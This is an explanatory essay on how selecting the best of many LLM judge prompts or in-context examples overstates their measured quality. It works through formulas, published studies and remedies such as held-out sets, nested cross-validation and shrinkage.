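*The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) gives a rough formula for prompts of equal quality. If a user tests $M$ prompts on $k$ labelled items, the winner's score overstates its quality by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M/k}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the result on a single item. If 60 judge prompts each agree with people on 80% of items, $\sigma$ is 0.4, and the formula gives an overstatement of about 11 percentage points on 100 items. The formula is accurate only for very large numbers of prompts, and a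 more exact calculation gives about 9 points. Both figures assume that the prompts make unrelated errors. In practice many prompts fail on the same hard items, which makes the overstatement smaller.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Candidates usually do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Write the measured agreement of candidate $i$ as

$$M_i = \mu + Q_i + E_i + C.$$

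Here $\mu$ is the average true agreement of all possible candidates, $Q_i$ is candidate $i$'s true advantage over that average, and $E_i$ is its own measurement error. $C$ is the error that all candidates share because the user tests them on the same texts. If the set contains unusually easy texts, $C$ raises every score. It cancels when the user compares candidates, so it doesn't affect which one wins.

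Suppose $Q_i$ and $E_i$ are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $q$ and $e$. A candidate's measured lead over the average, $Q_i + E_i$, then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q^2+e^2}$. Let $\kappa_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, which is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.32 for 60 and 2.81 for 240. The best of $n$ candidates has an expected measured lead of $\kappa_n\sqrt{q^2+e^2}$.

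Quality accounts for a share $q^2/(q^2+e^2)$ of the variance in measured leads. For normal variables, this is also the share of any given lead that is real, on average. Multiplying the winner's lead by this share gives the real gain, and the rest is overstatement:

$$\text{real gain} = \frac{q^2}{\sqrt{q^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_n, \qquad \text{overstatement} = \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{q^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_n.$$

The table uses $q = 0.03$. Gains are over an average candidate, not over the user's old prompt.

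| Candidates | $e$ | Apparent gain | Real gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.077 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| 60 | 0.04 | 0.116 | 0.042 | 0.074 |
| 240 | 0.04 | 0.140 | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| 60 | 0.02 | 0.084 | 0.058 | 0.026 |

With 60 candidates and an $e$ of 0.04, only 36% of the apparent gain is real. Quadrupling the labelled set halves $e$ and raises the real gain to 0.058. Quadrupling the number of candidates raises it only to about 0.051 and makes the reported figure more misleading. Either change quadruples the number of judge calls, but only the larger labelled set requires more human scores. Ten candidates give two thirds of the real gain from 60.

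An $e$ of 0.04 is plausible for a set of 100 texts. With that many texts, a correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.075, and if the candidates share 70% of the error variance, the remaining error has a standard deviation of about 0.04. Under these assumptions, the best of 60 candidates has about a 95% chance of being truly better than an average candidate, so the search is worthwhile even though the reported score is far too high.

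*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same result and tests it. Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type and solving maths problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the researchers scored every rewrite on 600 items not used in the search. In nine settings, they compared the observed share of the winner's lead that was real with the share predicted by the normal formula, which was off by 0.064 on average. The formula was too optimistic where a few rewrites were very bad, because those widen the spread in quality without making the best rewrites any better. When the winner was chosen using only 16 items, between 1% and 51% of its measured lead was real, depending on the setting.

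### AutoCalibrate's labelled set

AutoCalibrate uses the same labelled set at every stage, from drafting the criteria to picking the winner. Liu and colleagues' September 2023 preprint, marked as work in progress, reports correlations with human scores on six datasets but doesn't mention a separate test split or give the size of the labelled set. The version published at LREC-COLING 2024 may specify both. If the reported correlations include the labels used for selection, they are too high by an unknown amount.

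A small amount of noise could produce gains of the size reported. AutoCalibrate's average correlation was higher than GPT-4's without criteria by 0.036 on SummEval and 0.060 on NewsRoom. If all 60 drafts had been exactly as good as no criteria, chance errors with standard deviations of 0.016 on SummEval and 0.026 on NewsRoom would have put the winners that far ahead. Averaging over four qualities doesn't remove the problem, because the search picks a separate winner for each quality and overstates all four. For the same reason, AutoCalibrate's lead over the version without criteria in all ten ablation comparisons isn't very reassuring.

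The gains are probably not all luck. Wen and colleagues searched over whole prompts and found large improvements on data they had reserved for the final test. An average draft of the criteria may also be better than none. Liu and colleagues published their best criteria, so anyone can test them on newly labelled summaries.

### Tuned judges on new items

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) needed an LLM judge to rate how faithfully a sentence expressed a set of facts. They had people rate 540 sentences from 1 to 5, and repeatedly revised the judge's prompt while running it on DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. They then froze the prompt, rated another 108 sentences, and tried the prompt with other models. The table shows the judge's agreement with the human ratings, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements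 more than small ones.

| Judge | 540 sentences used for tuning | 108 held-out sentences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| Claude Opus 5 (low reasoning) | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high reasoning) | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (low reasoning) | 0.700 | 0.750 |

DeepSeek's agreement fell by 0.205. The new sentences weren't harder in general, since the other judges' agreement changed by 0.05 at most. Only DeepSeek's mistakes had guided the revisions, so the likely explanation is overfitting, as Kochelka and colleagues suggest. Noise between runs is too small to explain the drop, because rerunning DeepSeek on the tuning sentences changed its kappa by only about 0.02. The sample of 108 is small, though, so the true drop could be quite a bit smaller or larger.

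The choice of judge mattered for the study's main question, whether models are less faithful to facts that contradict their own knowledge. The estimated penalty for false facts was 0.177 points with DeepSeek as the judge and 0.049 with Kimi. Without the held-out sentences and the other judges, the researchers could have reported an effect more than three times as large.

Judges in other studies also did worse on new items. The SPEAR prompt for employment type did much worse on one half of its items than on the other, and Lail and Markham's blend of two models lost its advantage on held-out data. Hu and Tang measured the effect of set size in a preregistered study. After many rounds of rewriting, the final instruction's score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. With two popular optimisers and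 16 validation items, the measured gain exceeded the held-out gain by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2. These were classification and maths tasks, but the selection step is the same for a judge.

Labelled sets this small are common in work on judges. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* used ten questions as its test, and the judge's disagreements with people on completeness fell from seven to five. Kleinkop and colleagues compared thirteen candidates at each update of Rubric Synthesis, and the second update used at most 20 conversation turns by default. Even so, they found that the best of thirteen stayed better on new data of the same kind. They measured error on turns that arrived after each update, so selection did not inflate the large gains they found before the data changed.

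### Choosing a prompt with five labels

The problem is older than LLM judges. Researchers who were impressed in 2021 by how well GPT-3 learned from a handful of examples had often used many more labelled items to choose its prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, tested how well a prompt can be chosen using only the five examples that go into it. They had nine models complete 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces, with about 12 prompts for each kind.

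The researchers compared prompts using cross-validation. They gave the model four of the five examples and measured how much probability it assigned to the right answer for the fifth. They repeated this with each example left out in turn and chose the prompt with the best average.

The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt had about a 56% chance of beating an average one. There was also about a 27% chance that choosing this way lowered accuracy by around 13%. The normal model gives a loosely similar result, though the two settings use different measures. With five labels instead of 100 and 12 candidates instead of 60, the winner's chance of beating an average candidate falls from 95% to about 61%.

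### Choosing examples by their average performance

AutoCalibrate tests complete sets of criteria. Schoch and Ji (2025) instead tried to find individual examples that work well regardless of their order or the other examples in the prompt. They published the outcome, *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, at a workshop on negative results.

They ran five trials. In each, they drew 20 labelled examples at random and shuffled them 20 times. For every shuffle, they added the examples to the prompt one by one and measured the model's accuracy on 256 items after each addition. Each example's position varied between shuffles, so averaging over the shuffles should have isolated its own contribution. To compare examples from different trials, they expressed each average in standard deviations above or below its trial's mean.

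The selection test used Llama 2 13B on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. It compared a set of the six highest-scoring examples and a set of the six lowest-scoring with randomly drawn examples, over 20 shuffles. The high-scoring set always beat a prompt without examples, and its accuracy hardly changed with the order or number of examples. The low-scoring set did about as well as no examples. But with two or more examples in the prompt, the random draws had the highest accuracy, though they also varied much more.

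The winner's curse can't fully explain this result. If the high scores had been pure luck, the six winners would have done about as well as random examples, not worse. They may have been too similar to one another, so that each added little to the rest. Scoring examples individually can't detect that, but scoring whole sets or orders can. The successful search in *Order Matters* tested each order as a whole. Schoch and Ji ran the selection test on one small model and one classification task, so their result is a reason for caution about selecting examples by their individual scores, not a general case against search.

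### Held-out sets and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to set aside some labelled texts at random before the search starts. The user then drafts, selects and refines criteria on the remaining texts, and scores the winner and the old prompt once on the held-out texts. Summaries of the same article should all go in the same part. The test on the held-out texts must be final, because revising the prompt after a disappointing result and testing again makes those texts part of the search.

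Holding out labels leaves fewer for choosing among candidates. In the example with 60 candidates, setting aside 30 of the 100 texts raises $e$ from 0.04 to 0.048 and lowers the real gain from 0.042 to 0.037. This loss is small, but 30 texts are far too few to confirm the gain, because the measured difference between the winner and the old prompt would have a standard error of about 0.10. Reducing the standard error to 0.02, about half the expected gain, would take about 800 held-out texts.

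Hu and Tang found the same limit. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the bias in the reported gain on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. They also used held-out data to choose instructions, picking a winner on half of the items and keeping it only if it also beat the old instruction on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better than always keeping the top scorer.

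Users with no spare labels can shrink their estimate of the winner's lead instead. They calculate the spread of the candidates' measured scores, say 0.05, and estimate $e$ from how much the differences between candidates change when they resample the labelled texts, say 0.04. Subtracting the variances gives $q^2 = 0.05^2 - 0.04^2 = 0.03^2$. The share of the measured lead that is probably real is therefore $0.03^2/0.05^2$, or 36%, and a lead of 0.116 shrinks to 0.042. This takes no extra labels or judge calls. When Hu and Tang tried it with 16 selection items, it cut the average error in the winner's lead from 5.0 points to 0.6, although the estimate from any single run was imprecise.

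### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation lets every labelled text serve for both choosing and testing, though never in the same round:

1. Split the labelled texts into five parts.
2. Set one part aside and run the whole search on the other four, including the drafting.
3. Score the winner on the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has served once as the test, and average the five results.
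5. Run the search once more on all the texts, and use that winner.

Perez and colleagues used ordinary cross-validation, which gives each prompt a score, but the highest of those scores is still an overestimate. The nested version avoids this by testing each winner on texts that its search never used. It requires six searches instead of one. For AutoCalibrate with 100 labelled texts and 180 candidates, that is about 90,000 judge calls for each quality instead of 18,000. The winners' average score also describes the search procedure, not the final prompt. If the five winners score very differently, the search is unreliable, which a single held-out test would not show.

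Another option is to correct the score statistically. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes SIREN, a method that uses held-out splits to estimate how a tuned prompt will perform on new data after the tuner has reused the same benchmark items. In a test on maths questions, the paper reports average errors between −0.09 and −0.03 percentage points. The method assumes the search has already settled on a fixed shortlist.

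### Dropping weak candidates early

A few labelled texts are enough to rule out most candidates in a large search. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) compared 4,480 judges that combined seven open models with different prompts, temperatures and ways of ordering the answers. They tested all the judges on 400 human-judged comparisons, then the best 1,200 on 1,200 comparisons and the best 400 on 3,548, ranking them by both cost and agreement with the human judgements.

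Testing the judges in rounds took 29% of the calls needed to test every judge on every comparison, and cost about $2,100. The judges that remained after the first round were tested on more labels, which made close ones easier to tell apart. The standard error of a judge's agreement with people is about 2.5 points on 400 comparisons, too large to separate close judges, but only about 0.8 points on 3,548. However, a good judge can score badly by chance in the first round and be dropped. Dropping more judges early saves more money but makes this more likely.

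The finalists' scores are still overestimates, so Salinas and colleagues kept another 3,000 comparisons for the final test. The best large judge from their search of 4,480 candidates agreed with people on 49% of them, where guessing would give 33%. An existing judge prompt from Arena-Hard, run on GPT-4o mini, scored 50% but cost two and a half times as much per judgment.

### Averaging the top few

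A user can also keep the best five candidates, score each new text with all of them and average the results. This makes the judge less dependent on which candidate happened to rank first. In the example with 60 candidates, the top five have an average real gain of 0.032, compared with 0.042 for the winner alone. Averaging is therefore better than using the winner alone only if enough of the five candidates' mistakes cancel out to make up the difference.

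Equal weights are safer than fitted ones when labels are scarce, as AutoMetrics' failure on travel plans suggests. The search needs no extra judge calls, but scoring each new text takes five calls instead of one. A user with a held-out set can compare the five-candidate average with the winner before committing to the extra calls.
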